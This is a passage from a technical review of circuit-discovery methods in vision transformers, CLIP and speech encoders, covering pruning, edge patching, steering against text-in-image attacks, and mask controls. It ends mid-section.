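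The control, finetuning without pruning, matters a lot for measurements of single neurons. The researchers took the neurons with the largest effect on each class and measured how well they separate that class's images from others, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. The average was 0.853 in the dense model, 0.773 after finetuning alone, and 0.791 after pruning to 70% and finetuning. Without the control, the drop would have seemed to come from pruning rather than from the extra training.

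### The model's own decisions as targets

Training a class circuit to predict the correct labels can produce a mask that creates a rule the model does not follow, as Drori showed with a nonsense pronoun task.

In a similar test on images, the researchers trained masks to give the target class for pictures of an unrelated class, for example "alligator" for pictures of espresso. The resulting circuits gave the target class for 92.9% of new images, using 19.0% of the dense model's nodes. With random labels, the figure was 52.5%, close to chance, so the masks had found nodes that link one class to the wrong answer rather than simply memorising their training images.

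Training on labels also produced circuits that were better than the model at separating their class from the rest. In a model with 90% of its weights removed, the circuits did this with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the model itself.

The researchers therefore trained their main circuits to copy the full model's decisions, including its mistakes, so training no longer rewards a circuit for correcting the model. The circuit might still reach those decisions differently, since a mask flexible enough to learn the espresso rule might also find a new way to produce the model's usual answers.

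### A clamp on LayerNorm

Drori found that LayerNorm magnifies the signals of the few nodes that a mask keeps. This effect is large in vision transformers, where label-trained circuits forced to use the full model's LayerNorm scales lost 22.6 points of accuracy in the dense model, 19.2 at 70% sparsity and 11.3 at 90%. Circuits in the dense model depended most on the magnification, which would bias a comparison of circuit sizes between dense and pruned models.

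Freezing the scales during training caused a different problem. Replacing activations with their means can also make a token's vector much larger than normal. Dividing it by the original, smaller scale produces numbers too large for the computer to handle. Nine class circuits ended up with no nodes.

The solution was a clamp. Each LayerNorm divides by

max(scale in the full model, scale in the circuit).

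If the full model's scale is 10 and the circuit's is 1, the clamp divides by 10, so the circuit cannot amplify weak signals. If the circuit's scale is instead 40, the clamp divides by 40, which prevents the overflow. The circuit needs one run of the full model for every batch of images to supply the scales, so it cannot work alone.

### Comparing circuits at the same fidelity

With the same size penalty, masks on different models stop at different levels of fidelity. A smaller circuit might only be a worse copy. The researchers therefore compared sizes at equal fidelity, and they measured fidelity with Cohen's kappa:

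κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Each circuit was tested on 50 images of its class and 50 others. Agreement between the circuit and the model was measured with κ, which corrects for chance. If both answer "alligator" for 50 of the 100 images and they agree on 85, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.70. If a heavily pruned model recognises only 20 alligators, a circuit that never answers "alligator" agrees with it on 80 images, but chance agreement is also 80%, so κ is 0.

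To match the circuits, the researchers ranked the nodes in each trained mask and tested progressively smaller selections of the top nodes. For each class, they used the lowest κ among the models' trained circuits as the target. They then took each model's smallest selection that reached the target. The targets averaged 0.69, which is respectable but leaves a fair number of disagreements.

### Pruning did not make the circuits smaller

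At matched fidelity, class circuits in the dense model kept 15.0% of the nodes, or about 11,100. The pruned models needed slightly more.

| Weights removed by Wanda | Later training | Extra nodes, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Distillation | 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.78 |
| 70% | Labels | 0.75 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 90% | Distillation | 0.84 | 0.36 to 1.31 |
| 90% | Labels | 0.72 | 0.23 to 1.19 |

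Removing up to 90% of the weights did not shrink the circuits. They grew slightly, by about 4 to 6% of the dense circuit's size.

Circuits in pruned models contain far fewer weights than circuits in dense models, but only because pruning removed weights everywhere. A dense circuit has 22.8% of the dense model's weights, and a pruned circuit's share of the surviving weights is 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points higher. In DeiT-B, the pruned circuits had between 3.1 and 8.7 times fewer weights than the dense ones, while the whole pruned model had 3.3 times fewer weights than the dense model at 70% sparsity and 10 times fewer at 90%.

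Finetuning explains some of the increase in nodes. In a separate matching that included the finetuned dense model, that model's circuits were 0.24 points larger than the original's, and the circuits of the model with 70% of its weights removed were 0.83 points larger. Magnitude pruning to 70% increased circuit size more, by 2.12 points, although it left the model almost as accurate as Wanda did.

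The extra nodes may reflect the fragility of pruned models rather than more complicated decisions. When the researchers ablated random nodes, the unpruned DeiT-B kept 58% of its accuracy, compared with 35% at 70% sparsity and 7% at 90%. A more fragile model may need more nodes to keep working under ablation. On 20 classes, the researchers also tried replacing the activations of closed nodes with those from an image of another class instead of a mean. The increase in nodes at 90% sparsity fell from 1.46 points to 0.18, but the increase at 70% did not shrink (0.70 points with means and 1.09 without). Fragility is therefore a plausible explanation for the increase at 90%, which seems to depend on mean ablation, but a weaker one for the increase at 70%.

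Pruning did not separate the classes from each other either. In the dense model, 2.66% of the nodes belonged to at least 90 of the 100 class circuits, compared with 0.19% for random circuits of the same size. This shared core was slightly larger in every pruned model, and pruning hardly changed how much the circuits of related classes overlapped. The weights did split into modules more cleanly after pruning, as the 2020 work would suggest, so weights can evidently become more modular without the class circuits becoming more separate.

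The 15.0% figure may not be the smallest possible circuit size. A mask trained with twice the size penalty reached the same fidelity with about 7 percentage points fewer nodes than a larger mask that the researchers had trimmed down. This held for both dense and pruned models, so it affects the absolute sizes much more than the comparison between them.

### Choices that change the result

Changing the method can easily create or reverse a difference of less than one point. The table shows how much larger or smaller circuits were in the distilled model with 90% of its weights removed, compared with dense circuits.

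| Main choice | Difference | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in shuffled order | +1.46 points | All images of the class first | +6.1 points |
| LayerNorm clamp | +0.29 points | No clamp | −2.32 points |
| Matching by κ | +0.84 points | Matching by raw agreement | −0.53 points |

The first two rows cover 20 classes, and the third covers all 100. The numbers in the main column differ because each row also uses a different set of circuits or a different way of matching them.

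Image order had the most surprising effect. When all the alligator images came before all the others, masks on the dense model were smaller and less faithful than with shuffled images, while masks on the model with 90% sparsity hardly changed. Changing the random seed made little difference, and a second shuffled order gave nearly the same result as the first. An experiment that used only sorted images could therefore have mistakenly shown that heavy pruning makes circuits much larger.

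Whether pruned circuits are larger or smaller than unpruned ones depends on the clamp. At 70% sparsity, they were 0.77 points larger with the clamp and 0.18 points smaller without it. Neither of the decreases without the clamp is statistically distinguishable from zero. The safest conclusion is that there is no good evidence that pruning shrinks circuits, but it is less certain whether pruning makes them grow.

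Circuits also seem to share more nodes when their masks are trained on a broader task. Masks trained to give the right label among all 1,000 classes had a shared core of 11.9% of the nodes in the dense model and 25.0% at 90% sparsity. For class-against-rival circuits, these figures were 2.66% and 3.11%. The two methods differ in several other ways, but a mask that has to label every image must keep parts that aren't needed to recognize alligators.

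### What the revision changed

The first version of *Sparse but Not Simpler*, from March 2026, already concluded that pruning does not make vision transformers simpler, but it compared circuits without the clamp or matched fidelity. Circuits kept 29.0% of the nodes in dense models and 41.6% in models at 70% sparsity.

The explanation at that time was "representation spreading", the idea that with fewer connections each neuron can do less, so the model distributes its work over more neurons. In the revision, the gap is below one point and a direct test does not support the explanation. The test used small classifiers trained to recognise a class from a handful of MLP neurons. In the early layers, eight neurons did almost as well at 70% sparsity as in the finetuned dense model (0.880 against 0.884, where 0.5 is chance). There was no change in the later layers, and some loss in the early layers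 at 90% sparsity.

The first version also reported a higher circuit quality score for pruned models, 0.780 against 0.602. The score is defined as a circuit's relative accuracy multiplied by the share of nodes it removes, but the published values fit the share of edges instead. At 70% sparsity, the circuits had 12.9% of the edges and 89.6% accuracy, and 0.896 × (1 − 0.129) is 0.780. Using nodes gives about 0.52 for the pruned model and 0.63 for the dense one, which reverses the ranking. The pruned circuits scored higher because the calculation included edges that pruning had removed from the whole model.

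### Why training with few weights might be different

The study's hypothesis is that training a model with few weights produces small circuits because the model has to learn every behaviour through few connections, which makes compact circuits useful while it is still learning. Pruning starts from a dense model that already has a way of recognising alligators. It removes some of the model's connections, and the training afterwards rewards accuracy but not a simpler computation.

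Part of the contrast may come from counting different things. Gao and colleagues counted edges, and the pruned image classifiers also have smaller circuits by that measure. However, in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in most of the models trained to be sparse. Those circuits were found with free LayerNorm scales and with task labels as targets, so nobody knows whether the advantage would remain under the precautions used here.

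Two experiments on language models suggest that a finished model can still develop smaller circuits if further training pushes it in that direction. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, did this for one behaviour at a time. Each round has three steps:

1. Rank the edges by their estimated effect and remove up to 30% of the remaining ones.
2. Train a small set of added weights until the model's output through the remaining edges resembles its original output.
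3. Undo the cut if accuracy on the task falls too far or the model gets noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Across four tasks and eight models, the circuits were smaller than those found by EAP-IG in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without changing the weights gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 cases. The graph has the same number of possible edges before and after training, so pruning the whole model cannot explain the reduction.

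The condensed circuit belongs to the retrained model and could differ from the original model's circuit. On IOI, though, it kept 24 attention heads, 17 of which have roles that earlier researchers had documented. A circuit with matching accuracy in the unchanged model needed 61 heads, 36 of which had no documented role. Senthil Kumar describes the result as a sufficient part of the known mechanism rather than a reconstruction of all of it.

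The second experiment, in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse across the whole model. The researchers added a random gate to every possible connection between two tokens and trained the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its language-modelling loss near a target. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of these connections, and OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, used 0.44%. Circuits in the retrained models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. The drop in heads is important because heads are nodes, and weight pruning did not reduce the number of nodes in the image classifiers.

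These results fit the hypothesis but shift its emphasis from when a model becomes sparse to what its training rewards. They also involve different tasks, architectures and kinds of sparsity. But Yan and colleagues got circuits with fewer edges by factorising trained weights, without any training pressure towards small circuits. Their method changes the units of the circuit, though, and their main measure is again edges. The missing experiment is to train a vision transformer with sparse weights from the start and apply the same masks, clamp and matching to it.

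### Restoring a class's own circuit

The researchers tested whether the mask had found parts that the model relies on, since the size of a circuit cannot show this. They damaged the model by pruning it, then checked whether they could use a class circuit to decide where to repair it.

For the American alligator, the test works like this:

1. Find the alligator circuit in the dense model, using only training images.
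2. Prune the dense model to 70% sparsity, with no training afterwards. On the 50 validation images of alligators, measure how much the log-probability of "alligator" falls.
3. Give some of the deleted weights their original values again, choosing only weights that connect two nodes in the alligator circuit.
4. Measure how much of the fall this reverses.

If pruning lowered the average log-probability from −0.3 to −1.3 and restoring the circuit raised it to −0.4, the circuit would have undone 90% of the damage. After Wanda pruning, the researchers restored about 3 million weights for each class, or 3.6% of the weights in the model's layers. They summed the damage over all 100 classes before calculating the share undone, so badly damaged classes count for more.

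A class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda pruning and 81% from magnitude pruning. After Wanda pruning, using these circuits raised average accuracy on the classes from 70% to 84%.

Restoring any 3 million weights might help, so the researchers tried three controls. Restoring weights between randomly chosen nodes undid at most 22% of the damage. Restoring the circuits of other classes undid more, as one would expect because the circuits share nodes, but still at most 42%. To test whether the circuit helped only because its weights had narrowly missed being kept, the researchers also restored weights outside the circuit from the same layers and with similar pruning scores, which helped least of the three.

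This last control restored slightly fewer weights because some layers had too few suitable ones outside the circuit. The comparison was therefore repeated with exactly equal numbers. Restoring a class's own circuit undid 94% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning, while restoring the matched weights undid 8% and 6%. The class's own circuit undid more of the damage in all 100 classes. In DeiT-B, own circuits undid 79% of the damage from Wanda and matched weights 13%. For magnitude pruning, the shares were 69% and 8%.

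As a harder test, the researchers compared the circuit with weights chosen for the same class by methods that need less computation. These methods scored the weights using images of the class, and the researchers again restored the same number of weights.

| How the weights were chosen | Undone, Wanda | Undone, magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| The class's own circuit | 95% | 82% |
| Wanda score on images of the class | 65% | 55% |
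| Weight × gradient in the dense model | 39% | 66% |

Gradients from the pruned model did not work for this purpose, because the weights they selected made the model assign nearly every image to the target class. With the circuit's weights, the share of images from other classes assigned to the target class rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

This is stronger evidence than fidelity alone. The masks were learned without information about which weights pruning would delete, and the test runs the whole model, with ordinary LayerNorm and no ablated nodes. A circuit that worked only because the rest of the network was switched off would be unlikely to help here.

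The test reveals less about how the model recognises an alligator, because it repairs millions of weights at once and nobody has worked out what the nodes in the circuit compute. It also doesn't single out one circuit. Two masks trained on images in the same order shared about 65% of their combined nodes, and the one not used for the repair might have worked just as well. Restoration also raised accuracy on other classes, by 4.1 points after Wanda pruning and 8.7 after magnitude pruning, so some of the repaired parts serve other classes too.

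Dense circuits also give some indication of which classes pruning will harm. Classes with larger circuits tended to lose more accuracy at 90% sparsity, with a rank correlation of 0.44 for Wanda and 0.54 for magnitude pruning. These correlations were stronger than those for any factor that earlier researchers had linked to such losses, such as the model's confidence. However, adding circuit size to those factors clearly improved predictions of the losses of held-out classes only for magnitude pruning.

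In language models, *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes damage that ordinary tests can miss. Pruning can silence the components responsible for a behaviour such as IOI, or reverse their effect, while other parts of the model mask the loss. A model with reversed components may even have better perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Checking that the circuit's components survived pruning doesn't reveal the problem either, because a surviving component can have the opposite of its former effect.

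## Connection circuits in vision transformers found by patching

The class circuits in DeiT-III were sets of nodes, which show which parts of the model a decision depends on but not how information travels between them. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits made of edges instead. Their method, Vi-CD, is a greedy search like ACDC. It tests each edge by activation patching and permanently deletes the edge if the output barely changes. Vi-CD is the main test of edge circuits in vision, and because it learns no mask, it is a useful contrast to the cases with trained masks.

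### Earlier circuits in convolutional networks

Researchers studied circuits in image models before vision transformers existed. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over an image, and each kernel connects one feature to a feature in the next layer. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, used gradients to score the kernels that lead to a chosen feature and removed the low-scoring ones. For one feature in AlexNet, a circuit of 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it produced activations highly correlated with the original ones. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, traced whole concepts by repeatedly choosing the neurons with the strongest links to those already chosen in neighbouring layers. From 100 photographs of cars, they recovered every neuron of a car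 detector that earlier researchers had found by hand, along with some new ones. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, found several such circuits for a single image, for example one for the flags and one for the clock in a picture of a scoreboard, and also applied the method to a vision transformer.

### What had to change from language

Researchers can corrupt a sentence by swapping a name, but an object in an image, such as a zebra, covers many patches, so there is no single token to replace. Żukowska and colleagues therefore took their images from the *ForAug* dataset (2025). *ForAug* cut the main object out of images and used an inpainting model to fill the gap with plausible background. It discarded any background that was at least 80% inpainted, because such images tend to look synthetic.

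Since the background is the same in both images, patching an edge that carries only background information has no effect, so the search deletes it. Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the circuit should then reflect the object. But the deleted edges still carry the background from the inpainted image. If a model recognises zebras partly by the grassland behind them, the circuit benefits from the grassland without including the edges that carry it.

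They also simplified the graph. Each attention head usually has its own incoming edges, but in Vi-CD all the heads of a block share one input node and keep separate outgoing edges. ViT-B, the first model they tested, has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small. Its graph would have about 32,000 edges with separate query, key and value inputs for each head, but has about 2,000 with shared inputs. Because the inputs are shared, a circuit cannot show which head in a block reads a given signal.

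Vi-CD decides whether to delete an edge using a logit difference based on the score of the target class, whereas ACDC used the KL divergence over all possible outputs. Żukowska and colleagues argue that most vision classifiers have no fixed vocabulary over which to compare distributions. This is true of models that can match an image with any caption, but a classifier trained on ImageNet has a fixed list of 1,000 classes.

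For each class, they ran the search on 128 images that the model classified correctly. They chose each class's threshold to give the smallest circuit that kept more than 80% of the model's performance.

### Small circuits on ViT-B and OpenCLIP

The second model was OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with the vectors of the class names and picks the closest.

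On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached near-perfect accuracy on their class with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200. They were roughly ten times sparser than equally accurate circuits from EAP-IG, the gradient-averaging version of attribution patching, whether it averaged over 3, 5 or 10 points. Plain attribution patching was barely better than deleting edges at random. On OpenCLIP, Vi-CD again found very small, accurate circuits, while the other methods had low accuracy unless they kept many more edges.

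The accuracy figure is a weak measure of fidelity, though, because it covers only images of the target class. A circuit that output "zebra" for any animal would score perfectly on pictures of zebras. The test for the DeiT-III masks was harder because it also included other classes.

### Why attribution patching does so badly

This ranking reverses what Syed and colleagues found in language models, where attribution patching beat ACDC. One likely reason is that gradients in vision transformers are noisy. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests a correction that removes or rescales some of the paths gradients take in the backward pass. The paper's circuits are made of either neurons or sparse autoencoder features. The table gives their output fidelity, averaged over circuit sizes, where 100% is a perfect match.

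| Model and unit | Random circuit | Ordinary gradients | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, neurons | 24.9% | 26.3% | 61.4% |
| ViT, features | 30.2% | 74.2% | 94.1% |
| CLIP, neurons | 25.0% | 30.2% | 32.4% |
| CLIP, features | 27.0% | 52.2% | 82.3% |

The first row looks much like the result for plain attribution patching on ViT-B, with ordinary gradients barely better than chance. Correcting them more than doubles the score. Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD only with uncorrected gradients, so part of its tenfold advantage might disappear against a better baseline. But the correction hardly helps with neurons in CLIP, so noise cannot be the whole explanation.

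Attribution patching also scores every edge in the intact model, whereas Vi-CD tests each edge in the partly pruned model. That difference may matter a lot when the circuit has to be very small.

### Overlap between classes and between runs

Żukowska and colleagues compared circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Related classes had more similar circuits. The circuit for Pembroke corgis shared far more edges with the one for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or tench (a kind of fish), and the revolver circuit was closest to those for rifles and assault rifles. This suggests that the model reuses connections for classes that look alike. *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks* (Andrade and Konkle, 2025) found that in AlexNet, too, most pairs of categories shared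 much of their circuitry, although some pairs had clearly distinct circuits.

Circuits for the same class varied too. The researchers repeated the search 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 images, and the circuits had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. Two random circuits with 10% of the edges each would have a similarity of about 0.05, so the search consistently finds many of the same edges. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

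Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy, as in language models where either of two heads can do the same job. But circuits also became steadily more alike as the number of images rose from 8 to 128, so some of the variation is probably sampling error. Runs with many more images would show how much of the variation remains.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to keep only the stable parts. They delete each image from the sample with a fixed probability p, run the search on what is left, and repeat this many times. A component stays in the circuit if the runs select it with a probability above a threshold τ. With high confidence, that decision will then hold for any dataset that differs from the original by at most r added, removed or replaced images, where

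r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, for example, r is 4. On images unlike those used in the search, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 41% fewer neurons. The vision experiments certified neurons, not edges. The guarantee covers only the outcome of a particular search, so a method that always makes the same mistake would pass.

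Żukowska and colleagues also merged the circuits of two classes in OpenCLIP and found that the union could tell the classes apart without further training. When they searched directly for a circuit for such a pair, most of its edges had also appeared in the circuits of both classes. They had pooled the edges from all the runs for each class, though, which makes a match much more likely.

### Steering CLIP away from written words

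CLIP recognises text in images, which makes it easy to mislead. For example, it may classify a photograph of a dog with "orange" written on it as an orange. Rajaram and colleagues had already countered this kind of attack by removing a text-reading circuit. When CLIP had to classify traffic lights as red or green in images with text naming the wrong colour, removing the circuit raised its accuracy from 3% to 87%.

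Żukowska and colleagues worked with 13 words that were effective as attacks on OpenCLIP. To find the circuit for a word, they ran Vi-CD on images with the word added and used the original images as the corrupted inputs. They then steered the model in two steps:

1. For each component that sends a signal along an edge of the circuit, scale its activations to length 1 and average the difference between images with and without the text. This gives a direction v for every patch.
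2. When the model processes a new image, replace the component's activation h with h − α × max(0, c) × v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖² measures how much of v is present in h. At α = 1, this removes the text direction completely whenever c is positive.

| Text on the image | Attack success | Accuracy, images without text | Accuracy, images with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
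| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

The researchers chose the steering strength that cut attack success by 90%, so the size of that drop was decided in advance. The informative result is the loss of accuracy on ordinary images, which was only about one point for the first two kinds of text but seven points for text along the border.

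Steering the same number of random edges reduced attack success much less. Steering edges outside the circuit did not reduce it until the model's general accuracy had collapsed, and in some settings increased it.

The contrast was weaker in a second experiment, which used captions with words for weapons inserted. OpenCLIP wrongly matched harmless images with these captions 11.7% of the time. Steering with circuits for three kinds of gun reduced this to about 5%, but steering with random edges also reduced it to about 9%, roughly two fifths as large a reduction.

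### Does steering show that the circuit is real?

Żukowska and colleagues regard these results as causal validation that the circuits capture genuine mechanisms. The results show that the selected components carry information about the text that affects the answer. They are much weaker evidence about the edges, because steering changes a component's whole output. If a head has one edge inside the circuit and ten outside it, all eleven carry the altered signal, so a circuit made only of nodes could have passed the same test.

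A successful edit at a chosen location is also poor evidence that a behaviour resides there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied 16 attention heads that seemed to govern whether a language model answers truthfully. Simple edits, based on average differences in activations, worked far better at these heads than at random ones. But when the best possible edit was trained for each set of heads, the random heads often did just as well, and nearly as well as retraining the model for truthfulness. Steering with Vi-CD also uses average differences, so comparing it with random controls could mislead in the same way. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports a related result for language models, that the places where tracing located a fact did not predict where editing it would work.

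*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) also defends CLIP against misleading text in images, but it silences up to about 10% of the attention heads and uses no edges. This raised accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 22 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one point. The text-reading heads it found were all in the second half of the network, whereas Żukowska and colleagues found that steering only the early layers was enough. These findings could both be right, because *Dyslexify* changes only what the heads write to the class token, while Vi-CD also steers the patches. The patches may carry the text from early on, before the later heads copy it to the class token. Still, since defences at different depths both worked, a successful defence is not enough to identify a single circuit.

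A more direct test of the edges would leave every component intact and replace only the signals on the circuit's edges with those from the image without text. If the attack then failed, and cutting other edges from the same components did not stop it, that would be good evidence that the attack depends on the circuit's connections.

### Patching every edge or training a mask

Żukowska and colleagues list the amount of computation as a practical limitation of Vi-CD, since it has to patch each edge at least once. With about 2,000 edges and 128 images, finding the circuit for one class takes about 260,000 forward passes on single images. By a rough count, training an edge mask takes about as much computation. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained one on GPT-2 small, they processed about 96,000 examples. Each needed a forward and a backward pass, which together take about as much computation as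 three forward passes, so the total was equivalent to roughly 290,000 forward passes.

They are this close only because the heads share an input node. On the full graph of 32,000 edges, patching would take more than 4 million runs per class. With a mask, more edges would require more memory but would not by themselves require more training steps. Patching is therefore reasonable for a small graph but impractical for large models or finer units. As a shortcut, Syed and colleagues suggested discarding most edges by attribution patching and running ACDC on the rest, but that is risky in a model like ViT-B, where attribution patching hardly beats chance.

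Vi-CD's small circuits show that patching works better than uncorrected gradients in vision transformers. Whether patching also works better than a trained edge mask remains open, because Vi-CD's comparison did not include one. Running Edge Pruning on the same images and simplified graph would show whether Edge Pruning's advantage over ACDC in GPT-2 carries over to vision.

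## Weight and edge masks in speech encoders

Researchers have trained edge masks on speech models but have not compared them with a patching search like Vi-CD. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) applied DiscoGP, which masks weights and edges together, to the speech encoders HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. To their knowledge, nobody had looked for circuits in modern speech models before. Many of their circuits classify sounds better than the original models, which makes it hard to tell what was already in the models and what the masks added.

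### What a speech encoder puts out

GPT-2 gives a score to every possible next word, so researchers can directly compare its scores for "Mary" and "John". A speech encoder only turns a recording into a series of vectors. In HuBERT, a convolutional network first reduces the sound wave to 50 vectors per second, and a transformer then processes them. As *Towards Unsupervised Speech Recognition Without Pronunciation Models* (2024) explains, training hides some of these vectors and makes HuBERT predict which cluster of similar sounds each hidden one belongs to. An algorithm forms the clusters without human labels, so they don't come labeled with speech sounds such as the vowel in *bed*.

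Wav2vec 2.0 has a similar design but learns by picking out the true content of a hidden stretch of sound from among wrong alternatives. *HuBERT* (2021) reports that predicting clusters works as well as this method or better once the models are finetuned for speech recognition.

To get an answer such as "this is the vowel in *bed*" from the encoder, researchers have to add a classification head. *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026), a follow-up study, describes one that averages the encoder's vectors over the recording and applies a single linear layer. With 768 values per vector and 15 vowels, such a head has about 11,500 weights, compared with about 85 million gates in the mask over the encoder.

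### Tasks and controls

Three of the six tasks use recordings of 20 English speakers pronouncing syllables made of one consonant and one vowel. The model must identify the vowel, the consonant, or whether the sound is voiced (the vocal folds vibrate for "z" but not for "s"). The other three tasks are recognising spoken keywords, recognising a speaker's emotion, and telling real speech from fake.

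Wei and colleagues compared each circuit with

- the frozen encoder, where only the head learns;
- the finetuned encoder, where training can change every weight;
- a circuit found with a fixed random head in place of the trained one;
- a circuit found in an encoder with random weights, also with a random head.

They ran DiscoGP three times in each setting and averaged the results. The table gives the main ones, as accuracy on test recordings.

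| Model and task | Frozen | Finetuned | Circuit | Circuit, random head | Circuit, random encoder and head | Weights / edges kept by the main circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, voicing | 94.1% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 96.8% | 86.5% | 1.7% / 0.8% |
| HuBERT, vowels | 79.8% | 82.5% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 77.3% | 7.6% / 3.3% |
| HuBERT, consonants | 78.2% | 85.5% | 79.4% | 85.0% | 57.4% | 6.5% / 7.0% |
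| HuBERT, keywords | 97.8% | 98.2% | 91.4% | 93.9% | 79.7% | 5.0% / 3.1% |
| HuBERT, emotion | 63.4% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 58.4% | 1.9% / 1.7% |
| Wav2vec 2.0, vowels | 55.3% | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.3% | 74.3% | 3.1% / 0.6% |
| Wav2vec 2.0, consonants | 48.1% | 75.7% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 57.6% | 3.9% / 0.9% |
| Wav2vec 2.0, emotion | 59.6% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 65.3% | 58.5% | 1.2% / 1.1% |

The circuits are very small, and they beat finetuning on vowels. The fake speech results are harder to interpret because a classifier that always answers "fake" would get about 90% of that dataset right. HuBERT's circuit got 96%, just above the frozen encoder's 95%. The wav2vec 2.0 circuit got 88.7%, which is no better than always answering "fake", so the result isn't evidence that it can detect fake speech.

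### Circuits that beat their own model

A circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's behaviour, but the circuits that Wei and colleagues found are poor copies of their models, even though they classify vowels well. The wav2vec 2.0 circuit classifies 85.6% of the vowels correctly and the frozen model only 55.3%, so the two must disagree on at least 30.3% of the recordings. The HuBERT circuit and its model must disagree on at least 9.4%.

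Wei and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. The gates are extra trainable values, so learning a mask adapts the model somewhat as finetuning does. Removing weights may also reduce overfitting, which would lower accuracy on the training recordings but raise it on new ones. The second explanation fits HuBERT on emotion, where the circuit's training accuracy is 3.2 points below the frozen encoder's and its test accuracy is about the same. It can't explain the vowel results, where the wav2vec 2.0 circuit's training accuracy is 87.6% and the frozen encoder's is 57.6%, so the mask must have learned a good deal from the training data.

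Earlier work on speech had presented masks as an alternative to finetuning. In *Losses Can Be Blessings*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) froze the weights of wav2vec 2.0 and learned from transcribed speech which ones to switch off. With only ten minutes of transcribed speech, switching off 8% of the maskable weights gave fewer word errors than ordinary finetuning. They were inspired by the finding that masks can turn image networks with random weights into good classifiers.

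The random-head control also suggests that the mask learns part of the task. Wei and colleagues interpret the similar accuracy with trained and random heads as a sign that the encoder already contains the computation for the task, so that the result does not depend on a particular head. The control does rule out the trained head as the source of the circuit's accuracy. But a random head assigns each vowel to an arbitrary direction in the encoder's output, and HuBERT could not have learned those directions in pretraining. The encoder would presumably name only about one vowel in 15 correctly without a mask, but it names 88.0% correctly with one, so the mask must have learned to map each vowel to the direction the head assigns it. On HuBERT's consonants and keywords, circuits with random heads are even more accurate than circuits with trained ones.

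### What the random encoder shows

DiscoGP does worse in an encoder with random weights than in a pretrained one, commonly by about 10 points and by up to 25. Wei and colleagues conclude that pretraining put useful circuits into the model, arguing that DiscoGP would do equally well in both encoders if it merely built classifiers out of noise.

The two columns with random heads give the fairest comparison, since they differ only in the encoder. Pretraining adds 10.7 points on vowels in HuBERT and 11.0 in wav2vec 2.0. It adds 27.6 and 23.8 points on consonants, but only 5.1 and 6.8 on emotion. On most tasks, pretraining evidently gives the mask better components to select from.

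That does not show that the circuit already existed. A mask could build a new vowel classifier from pretrained parts, and do so more easily than from random parts. Finetuning also works better from pretrained weights than from random ones, but that doesn't mean the pretrained model already contained the finished classifier.

A mask alone can also make a random encoder perform well. On wav2vec 2.0, the masked random encoder reaches 74.3% on vowels, compared with 55.3% for the frozen pretrained encoder, and it leads by 9.5 points on consonants. Chance is about 7% for 15 vowels, so almost all of the 74.3% comes from choosing which random weights and connections to keep.

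A mask over single weights can store a lot of information. The mask on the wav2vec 2.0 encoder with random weights keeps 3.8% of them, and specifying which ones takes about 20 million bits. The vowel labels of all 10,329 syllables in the collection take only about 40,000 bits, so the mask had more than enough capacity to memorise its training examples. But it got 75.0% of the training recordings and 74.3% of the test recordings right, so it learned something general about vowels.

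The mask and pretraining can supply the same ability, so the score cannot be split into 74.3 points from the mask and the rest from pretraining. Frozen HuBERT gets 79.8% without any mask. Frozen wav2vec 2.0 scores low, but its vectors may still contain information about vowels in a form that a linear head cannot read from their average. A random encoder with a trained head and no mask would be a useful extra control, because it would show how much the head can get from random vectors.

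Wei and colleagues also report that circuits keep fewer weights in later layers on every task, but they do not establish why. In BERT, the layer pattern that Cao and colleagues found disappeared when they reset the encoder's pretrained weights. Making the same comparison in a speech encoder would show whether this trend comes from pretraining or from the masking method.

### Labels or the model's own answers

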